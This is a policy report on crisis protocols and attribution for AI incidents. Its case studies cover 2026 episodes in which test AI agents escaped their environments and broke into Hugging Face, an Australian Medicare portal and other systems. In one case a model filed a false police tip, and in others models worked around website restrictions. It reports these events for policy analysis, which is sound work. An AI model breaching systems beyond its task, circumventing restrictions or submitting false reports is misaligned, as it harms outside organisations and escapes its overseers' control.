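# Crisis protocols for AI malfunctions and misattributed cyber attacks

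## What would a crisis protocol for AI failures have to do?

A crisis protocol is a set of rules that governments agree on before anything goes wrong. The rules set out who tells whom what, how fast, and what each side does next. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on such rules for nuclear weapons and warships during the Cold War, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled between their capitals. Since about 2020, researchers and officials have discussed whether similar rules are needed for artificial intelligence.

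AI systems now take long sequences of actions with little supervision, including some that neither the developer nor the operator wanted or authorised. An AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, code or other programs, can break into a computer network in another country. A weapon or warning system with AI in it can fire or raise an alarm by mistake. Either would be an AI incident, meaning an event in which the malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system causes or threatens serious harm. The affected government has to work out whether it has suffered an accident or an attack, and it often cannot tell from the damage alone. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, warns that distrustful governments may have little time or information to make that judgement, so an accident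 could trigger retaliation. Specialists call this inadvertent escalation, a worsening of a conflict that no government chose and that error or misreading caused.

Even companies that cooperate need time to find the cause. According to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, first disclosed in July 2026 that an AI agent had got into its systems. Five days later, Hugging Face and OpenAI issued a joint statement tracing the agent to OpenAI's models.

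### Three kinds of event

A military AI system may misidentify something even when it follows its programming exactly, and so do something that its commander would not have wanted a person in the same position to do. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre discuss this case in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. If the system fires on another country's forces, those forces may not know whether the shot was a signal from the political leadership or a mistake. States have always had some of this trouble with each other's soldiers, as Horowitz and Scharre concede, but autonomy adds the possibility that no human intended the shot. Christian Ruhl gives a milder example in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024). A US drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants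 the Chinese armed forces to know that nobody intended whatever the drone is doing.

An intrusion by an AI agent is harder to interpret, because it may have no military element. A private company may run the agent, and the victim may be another private company. The company running the agent and the government on whose territory it runs may both be unaware of the intrusion. In August 2026 Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, looked at three incidents that had begun as tests and noted that in all three the testers had given an agent a task without fully monitoring it in real time. The victim has to judge who carried out the intrusion and who is responsible for it, which is called attribution. Misattribution means blaming the wrong actor or mistaking an accident for a deliberate act. The intrusion itself also doesn't show whether its purpose is espionage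 or damage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists among the standing features of cyber conflict that attack is a "lesser included case" of espionage. An intruder with enough access to copy a network's files usually has enough to damage them.

A crisis protocol would also have to deal with automated systems on two sides that react to each other faster than people can intervene. The usual comparison is with the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms responding to one another deepened a sudden fall that wiped out roughly $1 trillion. Exchanges afterwards introduced circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading in a stock. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that interacting military systems could run out of control in the same way. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021)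 reports that arms control experts raised a similar worry with a US government commission in November 2020. They feared that if commanders on both sides relied on AI, battles would move too fast for anyone to understand and stop them. Military systems would be harder to stop than trading algorithms, because an exchange can halt everyone's trading at once, but no operator can halt two hostile armed forces. A telephone call between the two governments would come too late to stop the first exchange of fire and could only help them prevent the next one.

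### Two ways to be wrong

A government harmed by an accident can mistake it for an attack and retaliate against a state that intended no harm. That state then sees the retaliation as an unprovoked first strike. Most writing on AI and crises focuses on this error.

The opposite error is to treat an attack as an accident. The government then waits for an explanation while the intruder stays in its networks or the rival's forces move. This is a real risk because hostile states have continued their operations even as AI agents have begun to cause accidents. In the same August 2026 post, Martin wrote that the Iranian state had apparently come very close the week before to cutting off the water supply of ordinary people in parts of the United States with a cyber attack that had nothing to do with AI.

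Suppose two governments guarded only against the first error, by agreeing that whenever one declares an AI malfunction, the other holds back for 24 hours. An attacker could then gain a day's delay with one message. It would also have a reason to run its intrusions through an AI agent, preferably one that belongs to a private company, so that it could always claim a malfunction. After the first trick, the victim would stop believing these messages, so the next honest one would fail too. Horowitz and Scharre see the same problem with a related proposal, that armed forces mark their autonomous vehicles to show how much freedom of action the machines have. They write in the CNAS paper that because a marking is a signal a military chooses to send, it is useful only where there are strong incentives to be truthful and few to deceive. A third country can interfere as well. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues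 (2023) note in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* that in a world with three major military powers, one may have an incentive to exploit crisis communication between the other two.

The receiving government therefore needs some way to check what it hears. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in a long-running unofficial US-China dialogue, argues that crisis channels should include technical means of telling a genuine system failure from a deliberate hostile act, in a reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. But a protocol that let the receiver ignore every message until proof arrived would be of little use in the first hours, before proof exists. A workable protocol has to accept some risk of believing a false message and some risk of dismissing a true one, because reducing either risk tends to increase the other.

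Some events are also partly deliberate. An August 2026 article in Just Security, a US journal of law and policy, considers governments that use AI agents in cyber operations and then lose control of them. Such a government could truthfully say that it never meant to harm a hospital, without mentioning the intrusion it did intend.

### A hospital network during a naval standoff

In a hypothetical case, warships of country A and country B have faced each other for three days around a disputed reef. On the fourth morning, a hospital network in B loses its patient records and laboratory results, and ambulances have to drive to other cities. The cause is an AI agent that a private laboratory in A was testing in what it believed was a closed environment. The agent got out, obtained working passwords, and disabled several of the hospital network's servers while pursuing its task. Nobody in A's government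 ordered this or knows of it. B's investigators trace the intrusion to computers in A, and B's admirals see that the country has lost hospital capacity just when it may be about to take casualties.

The setting is close to one that Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* uses, in which Chinese and American forces and their uncrewed systems crowd the South China Sea while the rhetoric heats up. The difference is that the accident here happens on land, in a civilian network, and through a company. In the first hours B has to answer at least these questions:

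1. What has stopped working, is the harm spreading, and how can the hospitals keep treating patients?
2. Is a person steering the intrusion or is an AI agent acting alone, and is it still active?
3. Who runs it: A's armed forces or intelligence services, a company, a criminal group, or a third state that wants A to take the blame?
4. Was the disruption the aim, or a side effect of something else, such as theft or a test?
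5. Is it part of the standoff? Do ports, power stations or military networks show the same traces?
6. Who is able to stop it, and do they know that they need to?
7. Whom in A can B ask, and what would make the answer believable?

B can answer the first question itself, and with luck the second and fifth from its own records. It depends on A for most of the rest. A's government does not have the answers either, because the laboratory has the logs and the ability to shut the agent down. Xiao calls the general problem an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI while governments hold the authority to manage a crisis. A line between two presidents can close that gap only if there is also an arrangement for the laboratory to call its own government.

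*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), an analysis of that year's agent incidents, finds that coordination failed among the responsible organisations as well as among the agents. For large cyber attacks on states, it recommends a designated coordinating authority, evidence that the parties preserve and share, and standing arrangements between public and private bodies. It cites a modest precedent for written procedures across a difficult border, in which Israeli and Jordanian emergency responders rehearsed a simulated earthquake together and developed a joint operating procedure for it.

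### What belongs in a protocol

A hotline is a standing direct communication link between governments or armed forces for use in a crisis. A notification, which might be sent over a hotline, is a formal warning to another government that an incident has happened or may have happened. A trigger is a condition that, once met, calls for a notification. A point of contact is a named office that the other side can reach at any hour and that knows how to handle a notification. In the hospital case, A would need a trigger that obliges the laboratory to report and an office to receive the report, and B would need a point of contact to handle A's message.

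All of these are confidence-building measures, practices that make rivals less likely to misread each other. The CNAS paper uses an existing division of such measures into four types: sharing information and communicating, admitting inspectors and observers, "rules of the road" for military operations, and limits on the readiness or operations of forces. A crisis protocol belongs mainly to the first type, but also partly to the third where it sets rules for how armed forces behave while the cause is unknown. Unlike arms control, confidence-building measures don't require anyone to give up weapons. Shoker and colleagues see an advantage in their being often voluntary and easier to change than a treaty, though this also makes them easier to abandon.

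Unlike a contact point, a regular dialogue brings officials together on a schedule to compare their worries and perhaps negotiate the text of a protocol. A dialogue can lapse without immediate harm, as the official US-China talks on AI did for more than two years after May 2024, but a contact point left unstaffed for even one night may miss a crisis. Xiao would have the two governments start with emergency contact points between the relevant agencies and expand them into a fuller mechanism as the dialogue matures. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues for preparing a protocol in advance so that institutions can activate it in an emergency without waiting for states to reach consensus.

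A crisis protocol also differs from rules that prevent accidents. Sisson separates "governance", which makes an AI-powered military crisis less likely, from "preparedness", which limits the consequences if one occurs. Sisson divides such a crisis into four phases: initiation (a technical failure, or a government's decision to use a system), action, effect and response. Testing requirements and bans on autonomous systems in certain waters address the first phase. A crisis protocol is mainly useful between effect and response, when the harmed state knows what has happened to it but has not yet decided what to do. That interval may not exist when automated systems react to each other within seconds, and in those cases states have to rely mainly on prevention.

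### Where the proposal came from

The idea began with work on weapons. In 2020, Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney examined confidence-building measures for military AI. In a CNAS paper in January 2021, Horowitz and Scharre sketched an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restrained dangerous manoeuvres by US and Soviet warships and set up regular consultation. The new agreement would contain rules of behaviour for autonomous craft, arrangements for sharing information about deployments in disputed areas, and possibly a hotline. They offered it as a concept for further study but did not advocate it.

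Two months later, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which the US Congress had created, took up the proposal in its final report and credited Horowitz and Scharre in a note. In the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because nobody could verify compliance. They instead recommended talks with Russia and China that might lead to an incidents agreement and to "automated escalation tripwires", which would stop a system from escalating in specified situations until a human intervenes.

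In October 2021, Horowitz and Kahn distinguished accidents, in which an AI system malfunctions, from escalation caused by leaders or operators using it inappropriately. A 2023 workshop hosted by OpenAI and a Berkeley research group, and reported by Shoker and colleagues, extended the ideas of hotlines and incident sharing to general-purpose models built by private laboratories. Participants could not agree on which model behaviours would count as an "incident", and the proceedings left out cyber risks as a subject for a separate forum. In June 2024, Ruhl called for a hotline covering both civilian and military AI, or at least an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing hotlines. In one of Ruhl's scenarios, a civilian system in a third country tries to get into critical infrastructure, and the United States and China might be only minutes from catastrophe. The two governments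 agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, and in early September Xiao listed communication mechanisms for major AI incidents among the things they could usefully develop.

In their CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre saw an advantage in rules for autonomous vehicles because other countries can watch how a drone or a ship behaves even though they cannot inspect its code. Other countries cannot watch an agent inside a hospital network in this way. Horowitz and Scharre also doubted that the United States, China and Russia had clearly shared interests concerning behaviour in cyberspace, and confidence-building measures there would struggle without them. Such measures are more promising for accidents, since neither government wants them to happen. But to convince B that the hospital attack was an accident, A might have to disclose what its most advanced agents can do and how one of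 them escaped.

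## What happened when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

The closest real cases to the hospital example date from 2026, when AI agents from the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computers during internal tests. Nobody at either company had asked the agents to break in, and the intrusions did far less damage than the one in the example. These cases are useful here because the companies and some of the victims have since published dates. For most of the intrusions, the dates show when the act took place, when the victim and the developer each noticed, when someone connected the two discoveries, and when a government heard about it.

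### Hugging Face, July

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. The agents, which ran mainly on a research model that the company never meant to release, were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but they got out. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they compromised parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service while looking for material that would help them solve the test. They went from a single machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

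Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days and went public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that autonomous AI agents carried out from beginning to end. The company knew in some detail what the intruder had done because it had used its own AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It did not know who the intruder was. It wrote that the agents might be running on a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated, or on a freely downloadable model with no restrictions. In both cases the company assumed there was an attacker, and it reported the incident to law enforcement. The post does not mention the possibility that a test had gone wrong at another AI company. This was a mild case of misattribution, since Hugging Face blamed nobody by name.

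The investigators first sent the attack logs to leading commercial models for analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. A government could face the same problem. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own machines. It advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

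OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an internal monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which, according to the company, had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Staff began to stop the test about five and a half hours later, still without connecting it to the intrusion.

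On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found login credentials for Hugging Face among files the agents had stored in an account on a third company's platform. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. Its own investigation had also found the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server. The two companies concluded from these matches that they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

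The two companies' investigators found the answer within a day of comparing their evidence. The companies were on good terms, and each was willing to tell the other which credentials and account names it had found. Rival intelligence services would hesitate to share such details.

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice the problem. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet when it was not supposed to. On 27 June, the monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in the same kind of test, but the on-call staff investigated and advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline and rebuilt it with tighter settings. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the public internet again the next day. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some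 of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. A rule that a laboratory must report "as soon as it knows" would have to specify whose knowledge counts, since the on-call staff knew on 27 June that agents were misbehaving, but the company did not know until 20 July that they had harmed anyone outside.

OpenAI took longer to make sure it had stopped the agents than to identify them. By 23 July staff had reported that everything running on the research model's family was shut down, but they then found one more version and switched it off on 29 July. If OpenAI had assured a foreign government on 23 July that no version was still running, it would have made an honest mistake, but a suspicious government might have thought it was lying.

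### The Medicare portal, June to September

After the Hugging Face incident OpenAI went back through the records of billions of agent runs to look for other misbehaviour. The search turned up an older case. In June an agent researching medical spending had got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal with aggregate figures on Australian health spending and drug subsidies. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian authorities had noticed at the time. In November the responsible minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, from which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) assembles a chronology. The main dates, in Australian Eastern time, are these:

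- 19 June, between about 4 and 5 a.m. (still 18 June in the United States): the agent enters the portal and retrieves both public and non-public data.
- 12 August: by this date OpenAI's security team has an internal record of the breach.
- 10 September, 2.42 a.m.: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- 11 September, 2.12 p.m.: the agency's security staff come across the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily sweep of the mailbox.
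- 14 September: after a weekend, they start to check whether the security flaw in the email is real.
- 15 September: they confirm that it is.
- Nine days after the email: the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute have now all heard of the breach.

OpenAI wrote to the agency 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after discovering it. It attributed the delay after discovery to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Before writing, the company had a chance to tell the government more directly on 1 September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, but Altman did not mention the breach, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which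 cites Guardian Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary hearing that the company should have informed those affected much earlier.

The email reached the right agency, but through a channel meant for much less urgent news. In it, OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability", offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and said it had found no sign of access to patient records. The staff treated it like any tip about a flaw and first tested whether the flaw existed. An internal heads-up on 14 September mentioned "a potential vulnerability". The email also disclosed that a foreign company's AI agent had already been inside a government system, but this did not prompt anyone to telephone the national cyber coordinator that day. Both sides share the blame for this part of the delay, because OpenAI chose the address and the wording, and the agency had no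 procedure for singling out such a message.

Even after senior offices learned of the breach, the government was not confident it understood what the agent had been doing until officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two days later, after a phone call with Altman, and complained about both the delay and the manner of the notification. The tabled messages show that government staff had also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

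Marles called the impact relatively minor. The government had also looked into the agent's visits to three other Australian health and crime statistics sites and found them entirely normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

### Anthropic's searches of its own records

Two days after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests because it had found signs that its model Claude had accessed the internet during some of them. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, according to maxrave.dev's *Anthropic says Claude reached real systems during three cybersecurity evaluation incidents*. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. None of the three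 had detected anything before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach one of them when Fortune (2026) covered the report.

The test instructions given to these models described a simulated environment without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the environment online, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains. The models therefore treated real systems as part of the exercise. One stopped when it concluded that the system it had breached was not part of the exercise.

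The first search was also incomplete. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, but missed a set that also turned out to involve internet access. In August, while preparing records for METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic found the missing set. It contained a fourth intrusion, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months.

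Anthropic then widened its search from cybersecurity tests to other tests in which Claude had access to the live internet, and to the company's own everyday use of the model. On 9 October it reported more unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US federal, state and local government agencies. These were less serious than the earlier intrusions. Anthropic describes most of them as "persistence", in which Claude cannot finish a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that in one case an unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Anthropic withheld most of the organisations' names at their request.

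The case with the best dates is a false police tip, not a break-in. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders, it submitted a tip saying it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, and the police called the delay unacceptable, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic's own date for the notification is 8 October, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*. The police had been unaware of the tip until they were notified, as Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports. For nearly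 twelve weeks, an official system held what looked like a human witness's statement. It did no harm because a spam filter happened to catch it before it reached an investigator, but a false report to a body that watches for military or public health emergencies might not be filtered out.

Central government was the last to hear about the incidents, which Anthropic had discovered in late September. The company contacted the Super Intelligence Force, the new White House unit for AI, on 9 October, the day of the report. The unit then issued a statement, quoted in Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, that passed on the company's assurances that the events were in the past, the activity had stopped, and nothing similar was happening. These are roughly what a foreign government would want to hear first. The White House gave no sign that it had checked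 these assurances. On the same day, officials announced that AI companies must from now on notify affected parties and deal with such incidents.

### Where the time went

The table counts days from the first day of each act.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the act | 11–13 July | 19 June | 18 July |
| Developer traces it to its own model | day 9 | by day 54 | day 72 |
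| Wait between that discovery and telling the victim | none | at least 29 days | 9 days |
| Victim becomes aware | by day 5, through its own monitoring | day 84, on reading OpenAI's email | day 81, from Anthropic |
| Authorities informed | law enforcement by day 5, by the victim | Prime Minister's office and cyber coordinator by day 92 | White House unit on day 83 |
| Public announcement | day 5 by the victim, day 10 by OpenAI | day 97 | day 83 |

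In the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, much of the delay came before the developer knew anything had happened. A strict duty to report within hours of discovery would have brought the Medicare warning forward by about a month and the Philadelphia warning by nine days. Only closer monitoring could have shortened the weeks before discovery, when the evidence was in the companies' own records but had not been read. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company has since built, which monitors its models for attempts to break out of a test and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

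The total delay is also a poor measure of how dangerous a case was, because a victim can misread an intrusion only while it knows of the intrusion and has no explanation for it. In the Hugging Face case, that period lasted about a week. In the other two cases there was no such period, because the victims learned of the act and its cause from the same message. Australia had not detected the breach itself. If its security agencies had found an unexplained intruder in a government health system on 20 June, they might have waited until September for an explanation, given how slowly OpenAI actually moved. An enquiry might have led OpenAI to check its logs sooner, but the agencies would have had to guess whom to ask. Better detection by victims makes such waits more likely unless developers also identify and report their agents' intrusions faster.

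None of the messages used a channel that the two sides had agreed on in advance. OpenAI first spoke to Hugging Face as a customer and wrote to Australia through a public mailbox. Anthropic contacted organisations one by one and could not reach one of them for some days. In a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI acknowledged that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting this kind of model behaviour. Its framework for tracking and disclosing such cases followed in September, about a week before the Medicare breach became public.

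We can learn much less from these cases about what a hostile government would do. No state retaliated against another, and none had an obvious reason to. The Medicare case was the only one in which an agent from one country got into another government's system, and those two countries are allies. The data were not sensitive, and there was no military standoff that might have made the breach look hostile. Albanese could call Altman, and his government accepted that the act was unintended. It responded with a public rebuke, a taskforce and an inquiry into whether OpenAI had broken the law. A rival of the United States would have had much less reason to trust the same email and offer of a briefing from an American company.

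The known cases are also a biased sample. Apart from Hugging Face, every victim with a published account learned of the incident from the developer, after the developer had searched its own records and decided to disclose what it found. If a developer never searched, or searched and didn't disclose, its agents' intrusions would be missing from the table.

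## How are cyber attacks attributed, and how could an AI agent's act be blamed on the wrong state?

In most of the 2026 cases the developer told the victim what had happened. Without such a message, the victim has to work out who was behind the intrusion. This attribution takes three different judgements. Investigators establish which machines and tools the intruder used. Political leaders decide which government to hold to account and how sure they are. Lawyers ask whether the act legally counts as that government's. In the hospital example, B's investigators could be right that the intrusion came from computers in A, and B's leaders could still be wrong to blame A's armed forces.

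### Machines and tools

Investigators begin with the machine that connected to the victim's network. It often belongs to someone other than the attacker, because intruders route their traffic through rented servers or the computers of earlier victims. Investigators then must get records from each owner along the route, sometimes in several countries. Meanwhile, they compare the intrusion with older ones. *Six signals for threat attribution*, a 2026 guide for analysts, lists what they weigh: the victim, the apparent reason for choosing it, and the intruder's working habits, software, servers, and any traces of identity.

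Governments combine technical evidence with information from other sources. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) includes informants, intercepted communications, history and geopolitics among these. Such information can settle a case that the technical evidence leaves open, but it can also mislead. An analyst who knows that two countries are in a standoff will find it easier to believe that one has attacked the other.

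### Naming a government

The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) is an example of a finished political attribution. It names a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and lists the unit's attacks. British analysts judged that the unit had almost certainly carried out all of them, which they define as a probability of 95% or more. *Official public political attribution of cyber operations*, a study from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that only some official attributions mention evidence and very few state a level of confidence.

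Public attribution is also slow. In the British list, the gap between an attack and its public attribution ranges from about four months, for attacks on Georgian websites in October 2019, to more than four years, for the power cut in Ukraine in December 2015. These gaps overstate how long the analysis took, because a government may know the answer long before it finds it useful to say so. But B's leaders would have to decide within hours or days, probably on much thinner evidence than the British had.

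### When a private act counts as the state's

Legal analysis usually starts with the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat many of them as existing law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations. A private company's conduct is normally not attributable to a state, even if the company's computers are on that state's territory. The table applies the main rules to the hospital case.

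| Who ran the agent in A | Does the intrusion count as A's act? |
|---|---|
| A private laboratory in its own test, without the government's knowledge | No |
| A private laboratory that receives government money | Not for that reason alone |
| A company acting on the government's instructions, or under its direction or control | Yes, for that conduct (Article 8) |
| A company exercising governmental authority that A's law has given it | Yes, even if it exceeds that authority (Articles 5 and 7) |
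| A's armed forces or an intelligence service | Yes, even if the unit disobeyed its instructions (Articles 4 and 7) |
| Anyone, if A's government later acknowledges and adopts the act as its own | Yes, to that extent (Article 11) |

Lawyers disagree about how much control Article 8 requires. The commission's commentary, reproduced in the online casebook of the ICRC (the International Committee of the Red Cross), discusses two leading cases. The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support for the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, but attributed the contras' acts to the United States only in individual instances where it had taken part and given directions. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later reasoned, in the case of Duško Tadić, that the necessary degree of control may vary. On either approach, B would need to show more than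 a defence contract between A's government and the laboratory.

The commission wrote these rules with people in mind. An AI agent is neither a person nor an organ of the state, so the natural reading is to treat it as a tool and ask who was using it. That reading is harder to apply when, for example, A's government instructs a company to spy on a ministry in B and the company's agent goes on to disable a hospital. Article 7 holds a state responsible for conduct that exceeds its instructions, but it covers only state organs and bodies with governmental authority, and does not mention companies that merely act on instructions. Domestic law is unsettled too. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor, who argues that OpenAI would be liable if an employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that US law treats an agent's intrusion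 very differently, at least for now.

If A's own armed forces lost control of an agent, A might plead force majeure, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made it materially impossible to meet its obligation. Article 23 rules out this excuse if the state's own conduct helped cause the situation or the state had accepted the risk. A government that chose to release an agent into foreign networks would struggle to show that neither exception applied. It may also have failed in an earlier duty. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* discusses a state's responsibility for failing to ensure that an AI system complies with international law when the state develops or buys it.

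Even when the intrusion is not A's act, A may have a duty to stop it. *Due diligence*, an entry in a legal handbook from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, describes a general obligation on states not to knowingly let their territory be used for wrongful cyber operations. States breach this obligation if they knew or should have known of the operation, could have acted, and did not take all feasible measures. In the hospital example, A's government does not know about the intrusion on the fourth morning, so it is probably not in breach. Once B calls with enough detail to find the laboratory, A knows, and if it then does nothing, B has a legal complaint against A itself.

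Governments disagree about whether this duty is binding. According to CCDCOE, Australia is among a growing number of states that accept it as binding, while Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada have described it as a voluntary norm. The United Kingdom says there is not yet enough state practice to establish such a rule for cyberspace. Two governments could therefore agree on every fact about the hospital and still disagree about whether A had to help.

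The 2001 articles also limit what B may do in return. A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation but is lawful as a response to another state's wrongful act. B may take countermeasures only against the responsible state and only to make it comply. They must be proportionate to the injury and may not involve force. B must first call on A to meet its obligations, give notice of its decision and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. If B picks the wrong state, its response is unlawful, because honest mistake is not one of the six excuses in the articles. A government that believes it is under armed attack would invoke self-defence instead, which does not require these preliminary steps.

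### False trails before AI

In February 1998, intruders broke into at least 11 computer systems of the US Department of Defense. The systems were unclassified, but they held the logistics and administrative data that the armed forces needed to deploy. The deputy secretary of defense called it the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had yet seen. The United States was then sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf because Iraq had shut out weapons inspectors. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2023) show that officials asked whether Iraq was behind the attack, partly because the intruders had come through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq.

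After three weeks, investigators identified two teenagers in California and an older Israeli teenager who was guiding them. The episode, known as Solar Sunrise, is the closest precedent for a stray AI agent because nobody had tried to frame Iraq. The timing was a coincidence, and the Emirati provider was only a stop on the route. The United States did not retaliate against Iraq for the intrusions. Many of the records were in American hands and their owners were willing to help, an advantage B would lack. Harvard University gave the FBI its system logs, and one private computer owner changed a setting to preserve older log entries. Even so, legal restrictions slowed parts of the investigation.

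Twenty years later, Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, deliberately laid a false trail. On 9 February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer hit the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, disrupting thousands of computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). The UK government found that the GRU had tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers. US prosecutors called the attempt to blame North Korea a failed "false flag", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian intelligence officers charged by US for cyberattacks*. The deception eventually failed, but Britain did not publicly name the GRU until 32 months after the ceremony. South Korea could not have waited that long if the attack had come with troop movements on its northern border.

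A third hacking group, Turla, which Britain suspects is based in Russia, used another country's equipment. In 2017 and early 2018 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published two warnings about Turla's use of tools called Neuron and Nautilus. The NCSC's *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019) later reported that the tools were very likely Iranian, and that the Iranian hackers almost certainly did not know Turla was using them. Turla had also broken into the Iranians' own servers, copied their files, and used their control panels to send commands to their victims. It searched for more Iranian back doors at addresses in at least 35 countries. In some cases a tool had been installed from an address linked to Iranian hackers, and Turla had later taken it over. An investigator who found Iranian software controlled by an Iranian server could therefore have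 been looking at a Turla operation.

### What AI agents change

Investigators often ask who would want to do this to this victim. A stray agent has no grudge or strategy and goes wherever its task leads. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for help with a test. But almost any important victim has enemies, so investigators who look for a motive will still find a suspect. During a naval standoff, B's admirals could easily explain why A might want to disable a hospital.

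An attacker's skill is also becoming a weaker clue to who they are. An intrusion that needed a large team and months of work used to suggest a state or a very capable criminal group. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, published in 2026, says even mid-tier criminals might eventually acquire skills now associated with the US National Security Agency's elite hacking unit. It cites tests by the security firm Irregular in which leading models scored near zero on expert-level hacking problems in mid-2025 and 60% that autumn. OpenAI's test agents have since broken into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

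An agent may also use other people's equipment, much as Turla did, but without intending to deceive. If it finds a working password for a server in a third country and continues from there, the victim's logs will show an address in that country. The software may provide little evidence of who is responsible, since an agent can do much with free security tools that anyone can download.

The country where a model was developed also does not identify who is using it. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes how the Russian state group APT28 attacked Ukrainian targets with a program that queried an open model through Hugging Face, an American company. A laboratory in any country can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. If an agent built on that model escaped, investigators who recognised the model might suspect China.

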